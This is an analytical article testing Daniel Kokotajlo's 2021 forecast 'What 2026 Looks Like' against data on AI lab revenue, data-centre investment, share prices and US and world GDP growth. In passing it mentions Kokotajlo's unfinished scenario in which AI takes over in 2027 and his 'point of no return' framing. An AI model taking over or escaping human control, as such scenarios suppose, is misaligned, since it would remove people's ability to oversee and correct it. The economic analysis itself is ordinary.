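# "What 2026 Looks Like" and the economy: the 2021 forecast tested against growth and jobs data for 2024–2026

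## What the 2021 post said about the economy

*What 2026 looks like* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published it on the internet forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 was then the best-known language model, and ChatGPT came out more than a year later. The story goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. Most of it concerns what AI systems can do, how people use them and how they affect politics. A few sentences concern the economy. In them, AI attracts enormous hype, paying customers and investment, while the world economy keeps growing at its old pace.

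The post established Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), OpenAI hired him about a year later, and he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Alexander's article presented the sequel to the 2021 post, which he and Kokotajlo wrote with others.

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and so on. He aimed for the most realistic course of events he could think of, and when he cross-posted the story the next day he titled it *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He admitted that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and he expected the real world to diverge quickly. He gave no probabilities for his claims, which depend on one another. For instance, the 2026 chip shortage is a new one only because an earlier shortage in the story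 ends in 2024.

### The claims, year by year

| Year in the story | Economic claims | What they can be tested against |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots because they are fun. The chatbot market grows faster than the 30% a year then projected. | Sales |
| 2023 | Revenue recoups training costs "within a year or so". Venture capital flows into start-ups whose apps mostly don't work yet. | Revenue against the cost of training |
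| 2024 | The hype begins to fade. The chip shortage eases as new factories open. Any effect on GDP is "too small to detect". | User growth, chip supply, national accounts |
| 2025 | Training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million. Nothing on revenue, jobs or growth. | Training costs |
| 2026 | Assistants do "serious economic tasks". The stock market is "going crazy". There is a new chip shortage. Automation takes some workers' jobs. The new products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet either". | Share prices, capital spending, employment, world GDP |

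The last of these claims covers only the effect of AI products on worldwide growth, so neither a boom in the United States alone nor a fast year with some other cause would refute it. It also includes the word "yet", so it makes no prediction for 2027. The claim about workers is similarly limited. Kokotajlo wrote of losers whose jobs machines had taken over and added that the situation was "not that different from what happened many times in history". He gave no number and did not forecast a fall in total employment.

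Kokotajlo added material on GDP after publishing the post. The introduction quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's wish for a story that was specific about world GDP in every year, but the story gave no such figures. On the day of publication a reader asked what GDP growth looked like in this world, and Kokotajlo answered that nothing interesting had happened to it so far. The next day Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment research, posted a draft summary in the comments, describing the post as concentrating on qualitative detail and concrete impacts rather than abstract outcomes such as world GDP or the computing power behind the most expensive model. Kokotajlo replied that he had now edited in material on world product and training compute, which probably included the GDP sentences under 2024 and 2026. Those sentences state an opinion he already held, and there is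 no sign that he based them on an economic model.

### The measures

Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a period, adjusted for price changes. The 2026 claim is about world GDP, or gross world product, which is the sum across all countries.

GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If an AI company sells $100 of subscriptions and pays $60 of that to a cloud provider, its value added is $40. The cloud provider's value added is counted separately, and any of the $60 spent on foreign chips counts toward the GDP of the countries that made them. AI revenue can therefore multiply while GDP barely moves, which is one reason the story's claims about revenue and growth are compatible.

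A higher level of output is also different from faster growth. In one of the published estimates that *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects, AI raises the level of productivity by 15% over roughly ten years. Spread evenly, that adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth in each of the ten years. Afterwards growth drops back to its old rate, and the economy stays 15% larger than it would have been. Acceleration in the strict sense means that the growth rate rises and stays up. Two or three years of data can't distinguish between the two, so a rise in growth between 2024 and 2026 could at most show that one of them had begun.

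Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and GDP growth is approximately the growth of hours plus the growth of output per hour. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, which is how a boom in data centres contributes to it. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth left after accounting for increases in labour and capital. If AI were making the rest of the economy better at turning inputs into output, economists would look for the effect in total factor productivity.

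### Why flat growth was not a forecast of weak AI

Kokotajlo expected advanced AI soon, although a reader in 2021 could easily have taken the GDP sentences for scepticism about AI. In a comment added shortly after ChatGPT launched, he explained that his median date for advanced AI had been around 2029 when he wrote the story, and that AI took over in 2027 in his unfinished draft of the next chapter. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take twenty years or more had accepted the story without noticing where it was heading.

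The reasoning behind this combination is in an essay from seven months before the story, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, in which Kokotajlo (2020) objected to measuring AI progress by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, for example, had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano had defined a slow "takeoff", meaning a gradual transition to very powerful AI, as one in which world GDP doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a usual rate of roughly 3%.

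Kokotajlo thought both definitions tracked the wrong event. He argued that the event that matters to people who want to reduce the risk from AI is the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. Certain AI capabilities would bring about that point, and certain capabilities would raise world economic growth, each after some delay. The capabilities and the delays may differ, so anyone who expects the two events to coincide needs to argue for it.

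Kokotajlo then gave reasons why growth might well come second. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A system that costs a million dollars a day could be worth the price as a political faction's adviser, but would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Raising growth worldwide also requires designing and testing products, building factories and chip plants, and displacing firms that have already paid for theirs. He used European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth only picked up strongly around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy.

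*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a scenario close to what the story later implied. Very profitable AI products exist for several years, and everybody is excited about them, but firms have not deployed them widely enough to affect world GDP. By the time they have, AI research is far more advanced, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. In the comments, Matthew Barnett added a more conventional argument. Economists who study general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer have found that output can fall at first, because firms must pay for restructuring before they benefit. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point.

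By Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. A company could deploy one and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better version appeared. This objection applies directly to the story's 2026, where the assistants are software that customers can use without building new factories. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger as a case that growth *could* lag than as a case that it will, and much of it rests on a list of possibilities. If growth is a poor guide to how close dangerous AI is, then flat growth in 2026 confirms one sentence of the story but is very little evidence for or against his larger forecast.

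### What would count as acceleration

The 2021 text gives no threshold for accelerating growth. In a comment under the 2020 essay, Kokotajlo explained that he meant raising world growth to a noticeably higher rate, "say, to 9%+ per year". At 9% the world economy doubles in about eight years, which would be obvious without careful statistics. By that standard, the forecast was very hard to fail. Most readers would also call a lasting rise from 3% to 4% an acceleration, and this lower threshold provides a more informative test.

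Growth is a harder test to run because it is noisy. The pandemic shrank world output in 2020, and output rebounded in 2021. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, but that average includes the Depression and the wartime boom. The effects that informed people expect from AI are small next to such swings. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI advances by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, while typical baseline forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Ordinary variation in a single year can hide a gap of half a point. Statistical offices also keep revising their figures for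 years, and the first full-year figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

Some forecasters expect far more. Projections of how much AI will add to annual growth over the coming decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). An effect at the top of that range would be hard to miss in national accounts, but 0.1% would be too small to confirm.

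A reasonable test of the forecast is whether world growth in 2024–2026 stays within the range of the years before the pandemic. A rise of about a percentage point or more counts against the forecast if it lasts at least two years, remains after the data are revised, and is strongest where firms use AI most. A good year in the United States would not be enough, because the country produces roughly a quarter of world output at market prices, so an extra point of American growth adds only about a quarter of a point to world growth.

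Even flat growth would not quite settle whether the claim is right, because the claim is about what AI caused. A trade war or an oil shock could offset a real contribution from AI and leave total growth unchanged, so it helps to look at productivity and the sources of growth as well as the headline rate.

Anyone with no opinion about AI would also have predicted "no acceleration", which limits the credit the forecast deserves if it proves correct. But the prediction was less obvious among people who expected transformative AI soon. In the 2020 essay, Kokotajlo rejected an argument he had heard, that someone who gives even odds to transformative AI by 2032 must also give nearly even odds to world growth of 8% a year by 2025. The story also combined ordinary growth with a stock market frenzy and a rush of investment, which is more specific than predicting ordinary growth alone.

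### Earlier assessments

In February 2025 a LessWrong user scored 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly rows add up to 19 entirely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong, although the printed total row lists 19, 8 and 6, which adds up to 33. The scorer spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. They found the prediction that revenue would cover training costs among the most impressive. Among the worst misses were the predictions that hype would fade and that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, although one commenter thought the prediction about hype was exactly right. The scoring stopped at 2024, so it does not cover the stock market, lost jobs or world growth in 2026.

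Two months later, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", except for the dates of the chip export controls and of AI's success at the board game Diplomacy, and a predicted wave of propaganda that never came. Alexander was by then working with Kokotajlo, and the piece does not discuss growth. The group's later record is more mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the pace forecast in the sequel, *AI 2027*.

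Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 story in an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, but not that he had overestimated AI's spread through the economy. If anything, he said, he had "slightly underestimated it". For example, the story had hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, but by his count the number was already in the billions. He also criticised economists who rule out growth above 10% a year even with superintelligence, arguing that growth rates have risen enormously over history and that nothing in the mechanics of an economy forbids growth that fast. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to bet against living through an industrial revolution.

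He also cited GDP as evidence that he had been too cautious, recalling in the interview that he had predicted "no GDP growth in 2026 due to AI". That is a stronger claim than the one he published. In 2021 he wrote that AI products would not yet have *accelerated* world growth by 2026, and for 2024 he allowed for an effect too small to measure. If AI added 0.2 percentage points to world growth in 2026, the claim he recalled would be wrong, but the published one could still be right.

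## AI revenue, investment and the stock market

AI sales have grown much faster than the only rate mentioned in the 2021 story. The day after publishing *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo added a note about an article that put worldwide chatbot sales at around $2 billion in 2021 and projected growth of about 30% a year. He predicted faster growth. At 30% a year, the market would have reached about $7.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, sold about $27 billion between them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Their sales include coding tools and access to their models for other companies' software, so the two figures don't cover quite the same products, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

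### Revenue against training costs

"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that in 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recoup the cost of training a model within about a year. Kokotajlo based this on Gwern Branwen's estimate, cited in a footnote, that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year, about 20 times what OpenAI had spent on training it. That implies GPT-3 cost roughly $6 million to train. A model fifty times as expensive would have needed only two and a half times GPT-3's revenue to recoup its cost in a year, so training costs could rise much faster than revenue and the prediction could still hold.

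The prediction was right if read narrowly. Collier pointed out in the *Asterisk* interview that training costs passed $100 million, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $2 billion by the end of 2023.

But the training run is only one of a lab's costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* compares OpenAI's revenue and costs from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 until December. OpenAI took in about $6 billion. It spent about $4 billion running the models for paying and free users, and another $1 billion on staff. The remaining $1 billion had to cover other running costs before any of it could go towards the cost of developing GPT-5.

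OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Cape Fear Advisors summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The story's sentence covers only the training run, and a lab's sales can pay for that several times over while the company's losses exceed its revenue.

### Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Period | OpenAI, actual sales | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, actual sales | Anthropic, annualised |
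|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1bn | over $2bn (December) | – | $0.09bn (January 2024) |
| 2024 | about $4bn | – | – | $1bn (December) |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | – | $4.6bn | $9bn (December) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $10bn | $50bn (end of September) | $17.0bn | $65bn (July) |
| Latest | – | $50bn (end of November) | – | $80bn (end of October) |

Anthropic's actual sales figures come from its flotation prospectus, as reported by the research firm Sacra. The annualised figures for 2026 are Sacra's own estimates, and the earlier annualised figures are from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

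Annualised revenue and actual revenue for the year can differ by a factor of two. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualised revenue of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was only $4.6 billion because most of the growth came late. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure. A company can scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

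OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for sales through partners. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traced the gap to accounting. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

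This matters a lot for Anthropic because nearly half of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). On the published figures, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. If restating OpenAI's quarterly revenue raised it by the same two-fifths, Anthropic's would be about 1.2 times as large.

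Growth has slowed at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat over the two months to the end of November, when it was about 20% below the company's target. Forlini attributes this partly to competition and the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI told her that it is "rapidly growing". Two flat months make little difference to the assessment of the forecast, since sales were already many times higher than the story required.

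OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. The company also expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

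### How large the labs are next to GDP

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter sales, annualized, come to about $108 billion. That is about 0.3% of US GDP, which is roughly $34 trillion, and less than 0.1% of world GDP, which is about four times as large. Adding Chinese companies hardly changes these shares, because China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as the two labs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

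The labs' value added is smaller still, because they buy so much from other firms. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, mostly for computing power. Subtracting those payments, around $16 billion, from OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue gives negative value added. The official method would give a higher figure, since statisticians treat much spending on research and software as investment, but OpenAI's sales still can't be taken as an equal amount of extra output.

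InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's sales are to other businesses. When a law firm spends $100 on Claude, its own value added falls by $100 unless it sells more or saves money elsewhere. These sales raise GDP only if the customers get more done.

### Investment

Spending on data centres has grown to several times the labs' revenue. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) put American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5% of GDP. That is already a larger share than telecoms companies spent on laying fibre in the late 1990s. He also cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the whole data-centre build-out will be bigger than the building of the railways.

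Some of this spending would have happened without the AI boom, because companies were building data centres long before ChatGPT. Furman therefore measures the boom as spending above the 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, or about $440 billion a year. That is around four times the combined annual sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the data centres also serve search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

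"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted heavy investment in AI, but not where the money would go. In its forecast, venture capitalists back start-ups in 2023, companies stop training larger models in 2024 and spend their money on refining the ones they have, and investors pay for chip factories in 2026. The forecast contains nothing like the race to build data centres that began in 2024.

Kokotajlo's background assumption about spending was also slightly too low. In a note under 2025, he said he had adapted his training costs from Ajeya Cotra's forecast. He expected costs to fall and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than she did, and companies to be willing to spend "a bit less". In a later review, which a reader quoted in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's grading, Scott Alexander judged Cotra "pretty close on willingness to spend" and wrote that she had more or less predicted the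 rush to build data centres. Her serious error was underestimating how quickly researchers would learn to get the same result from less computing. She assumed 30% progress a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%.

Kokotajlo lowered Cotra's spending forecast when he didn't need to. He was right to raise her estimate of algorithmic progress, but a rate 50% higher than hers is still only 45% a year. Neither comparison is exact, since Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run and most of the $840 billion pays for other things.

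### Hype and share prices

In the story, hype peaks in 2023, begins to fade in 2024 and grows again in 2026. It fades because most people who enjoy chatbots already use them, so the number of users rises more slowly. In reality, customers and investors did not pull back in 2024. OpenAI's sales roughly quadrupled, Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $87 million in January to $1 billion in December, and the surge in data centre spending started halfway through the year. But many people did lose patience with AI that year, and public enthusiasm is harder to measure than revenue or spending, which may be why the readers who scored this prediction disagreed about it.

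The story's description of the stock market in 2026 is more accurate. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest flotation in history, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 4 December its shares had risen 45%, valuing the company at around $2.2 trillion, or about 27 times its annualised revenue.

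Investors have also become nervous about the labs' sales. AI shares fell on 8 October after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). They fell again on Friday 4 December on news that the figure had not changed. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 8% that day, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had also just faced a hostile Senate hearing.

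A fall of that size erases only a small part of four years of gains, so the market was still in a boom in early December. "What 2026 Looks Like" got the timing wrong. It predicted that investors would rediscover AI in 2026 after a lull, but share prices had been climbing since the end of 2022.

### Chatbot users

"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that by 2026 "hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots", mostly for help with everyday tasks. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. Most people who use chatbots do not pay, and ChatGPT has several large competitors, so total use must be well above the low end of the predicted range and has probably passed the top. Kokotajlo said the same in the interview. For comparison, his 2021 note cited 10 million active users in China as a sign of an established market.

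### Chips

In the story, the first chip shortage eases in 2024 thanks to "lots of new fabs", or chip factories. That did not happen, and Kokotajlo has conceded that factories take longer to build than he assumed.

His prediction of a shortage in 2026 looks right, at least for computing power. Anthropic told investors that computing bought on short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, and it is trying to secure capacity years ahead, as buyers do when supply is tight. The bottleneck may not be chips, however, since a lack of electricity or finished buildings would also raise prices.

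There is less sign of the "bewildering" number of new chip factories. According to Furman, US spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for building costs. That doesn't rule out a boom in chip plants, because the total covers every industry and much of the world's chip production is in Taiwan and South Korea. It does suggest that the American construction boom is in data centres.

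### How difficult the predictions were

At least one forecaster who had several more years of evidence than was available in 2021 still found, on reviewing their predictions for 2025, that they had been much too pessimistic about AI revenue and somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $17.7 billion in 2025. Their latest annualised revenue totals about $130 billion, though the two companies count partner sales differently.

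Forecasters had even less evidence in 2021, when OpenAI had one commercial language model and Anthropic was a few months old. "What 2026 Looks Like" was unusual in predicting that such models would soon earn back their training costs and that stock market investors would be wildly enthusiastic about them in 2026.

But the revenue claims were easy to satisfy. They would have come true at a tenth of today's sales, and a market growing at 40% a year would have been enough to make his note about chatbots correct. He deserves credit for expecting AI to become a big business quickly, but nothing in the story indicates he expected one this big.

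## Whether GDP growth accelerated

World growth has not accelerated. It was 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected it to slow to 3.1% for the year, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). On 4 December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its 2026 forecast from 2.9% to 3.2%, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

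| World GDP growth | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | about 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| OECD | about 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

From 2000 to 2019 the world economy grew by about 3.7% a year on the IMF's measure. It grew more slowly in 2024 and 2025, and 2026 will probably be the slowest of the three years. The 2026 figures are still forecasts, but another revision as large as the OECD's latest would only raise forecast growth to the 2025 rate.

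Global growth shows no acceleration under either common way of weighting countries. The IMF and OECD weight them by what their incomes can buy locally, which gives fast-growing poorer countries more influence on the total. The World Bank uses market exchange rates and gets lower growth figures. In June it forecast 2.5% growth for 2026, the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly 20 years (Lichtenberg 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*).

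The IMF's forecast for world growth combines a slight rise in rich countries, from 2.0% to 2.1%, with a fall in emerging and developing economies, from 4.5% to 3.7%, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. War in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Energy importers are suffering, while countries that make AI hardware are doing well. The IMF says "growth is being reallocated across countries", as quoted by Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

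### The United States

American growth has picked up a little since 2025 but remains below its 2024 rate. The economy grew by 2.8% in 2024 and about 2% in 2025. The IMF forecasts 2.3% for 2026, and the OECD 2.5%, according to the Chinese finance portal 中财网's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026). Growth averaged a little over 2% in the decade before the pandemic.

The recent quarterly figures look more dramatic. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the estimate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It attributed the revision mainly to higher investment and consumer spending. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the 4.3% figure means output rose by about 1.1% over the three months.

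One quarter of rapid growth is weak evidence of a lasting change. Growth was 2.2% in the quarter before. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that growth in 2025 rose from 0.1% in the first quarter to 4% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the fourth. Companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs early that year, and a long government shutdown depressed output late in the year. Chinn (2026) notes in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP* that the Atlanta Fed's running estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026 was 2.9% in late November.

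Even so, the third quarter was probably strong. Gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up wages, profits and other incomes, rose by 4.4%. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together rose by 5.8%, much faster than GDP. Some of that spending went on foreign goods, which makes AI investment difficult to account for.

### How an imported server enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending:

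GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company in Virginia pays $100 million for servers from Taiwan and $20 million to a local builder for the hall that houses them. Investment rises by $120 million. Imports rise by $100 million, which the formula subtracts, so GDP rises by only $20 million.

Statisticians subtract imported servers when they calculate GDP because investment includes equipment made anywhere, while GDP is supposed to include only what the country produces. The subtraction doesn't mean that the servers make the United States poorer. It doesn't fully offset the investment, because American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips and earn part of the price of a server assembled abroad.

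An estimate of AI's share of growth therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the last term of the formula.

### Why estimates of AI's share of US growth conflict

The best-known estimate comes from Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. He did not subtract imports, and he counted all such investment, including ordinary office computers and accounting software. Weak growth in those six months also made the share larger. BEA has since revised growth for the period upward, to an annual rate of about 2%, which by itself would lower the share.

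In November 2026, the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI contributed 65% of GDP growth. A share that large is hard to reconcile with any estimate that fully accounts for imports.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) examined the same 2025 boom. They found that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter, 62% in the second and 46% in the third. In the first quarter, technology spending added 7.6 percentage points to the growth of private fixed investment. Total growth was only 7.1%, so all other private fixed investment combined must have shrunk. The economists concluded that technology spending gave demand an exceptional boost but contributed less to GDP because so much of the hardware was imported.

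Carpinelli and colleagues also expect data centres to add to GDP once they are running, by selling computing services that are mostly produced domestically. The debate about imports tends to leave this out. They estimate that these sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment does, but that depends on data centres staying busy and computing prices holding up. Sales to consumers and foreign customers add to GDP directly, while sales to American businesses, like most of Anthropic's, add to it only if those businesses produce more.

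Menzie Chinn made the most recent calculation in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), two days after the revised third-quarter figures came out. He compared how much investment in computers and software added to growth with how much imports of computers, computer parts and semiconductors subtracted from it. The two amounts were about equal, so they roughly cancelled out.

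AI may still have contributed something to growth. Chinn's investment figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work, and some of the imported semiconductors go into cars and other products. He also pointed out that the accounting alone doesn't show the effect on the economy. Few American products could replace the imported hardware, so buying it abroad takes little business away from domestic producers.

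### Furman's simulation

In November 2026, Furman went beyond accounting and estimated how large the American economy would have been without the boom. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996. His input was the above-trend spending on data centres, which was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

He assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports. The import share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. The 75% assumption leaves roughly 0.3% of GDP in extra spending on American production. In the simulation, GDP is about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower.

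The rise in AI share prices matters more than the building work. Shareholders who feel richer spend more. When Furman included the stock market boom in the estimate, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

These are differences in the level of output. Spread over the two and a quarter years since the boom began in mid-2024, they add very little to annual growth:

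| | Effect on the level of US GDP | Added to growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone | 0.3% | 0.13 points |
| Data centres and the stock market boom | 0.6% | 0.27 points |
| All the extra spending, with imports not subtracted | 1.3% | 0.58 points |

The last row shows the effect of ignoring imports and is not a simulation result. US growth averaged around 2.5% a year over the period, so the data centres account for about a twentieth of it, or a tenth with the stock market included. Even the figure in the last row is less than a quarter of growth. Imports therefore explain only part of the gap between these figures and 92%. The rest comes from picking a weak half-year and counting all technology spending as AI.

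The results depend on Furman's assumption that the Federal Reserve responds to extra demand and inflation according to its usual rule. The economy was already close to full employment, so in the model the boom raises interest rates and discourages other investment, particularly in housing. Consistent with this, private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, although tariffs and other influences may be partly responsible. Furman also assumed that people base their expectations on past patterns in the data. If households are already spending money they expect to earn because of AI, the true effect is larger.

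The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI or from the new equipment. It also excludes spending on software, power stations and the AI companies' research, much of which is domestic, so the 0.3% probably slightly underestimates the AI boom's total addition to demand. But Furman noted that the import share appears from trade data to be above 75%, which would make the effect smaller. The stock market result is the less certain of the two because it depends on a judgement about what share prices would have done without AI.

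The boom could still add to growth for a while. Above-trend spending is on course to reach 1.6% of GDP by the end of 2026. If it stays at that level, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028. If it keeps rising by another half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be 0.7% higher. If both the data-centre boom and the share-price gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

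### Imports do not cancel for the world

Kokotajlo's claim was about world GDP, while most of the American debate is about US GDP. One country's imports are another's exports, so the two cancel in world GDP and the server's full value is included. The $100 million missing from US GDP in the Virginia example appears in the GDP of Taiwan and its suppliers.

The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026, after 8.8% in 2025, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). South Korea's growth is forecast to rise from 1.1% to 3.3%. Together the two countries supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware. Vietnam and Malaysia also benefit, with growth forecasts of 8.4% and 5.2%.

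By a rough calculation, all this has added at most about 0.3 points a year to world growth since mid-2024. The extra American spending of 1.3% of US GDP equals about 0.3% of world GDP. If every dollar of it paid for additional output somewhere, with no workers or factories diverted from other production, it would have raised world growth by about 0.15 points a year. Other countries are building data centres too. Carpinelli and colleagues report that most estimates place roughly half of the world's capacity in the United States, so doubling the figure gives the upper bound of 0.3 points.

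Starting from the producers gives a similar answer:

- **Taiwan** is about 1% of the world economy. If it would otherwise have grown by 3% in 2026, its boom adds about 0.08 points to world growth.
- **South Korea** is about 1.5% of the world economy, and its improvement since 2025 adds about 0.03 points.
- **The United States** adds another 0.03 points or so, on Furman's estimate for data centres alone.

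The total is about 0.14 points. It leaves out China and the smaller suppliers, but it suggests that the true figure is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.3. The 0.3 figure also seems too high because the IMF found that higher prices, not larger volumes, drove the increase in AI hardware trade relative to world GDP. Real GDP excludes price changes, so paying more for the same memory chips adds nothing to it.

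Effects of this size are no bigger than ordinary forecast revisions, so nobody could detect a contribution of 0.15 points in headline growth. In December 2025 the OECD (2025) forecast growth of 2.9% for 2026. It cut this to 2.8% in June, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth to slow to 2.8% in 2026 amid Mideast tensions* (2026), then raised it to 2.9% in September and 3.2% in December. Its figure for 2025 rose from 3.2% to 3.4% between December and June, when the year was over or nearly over.

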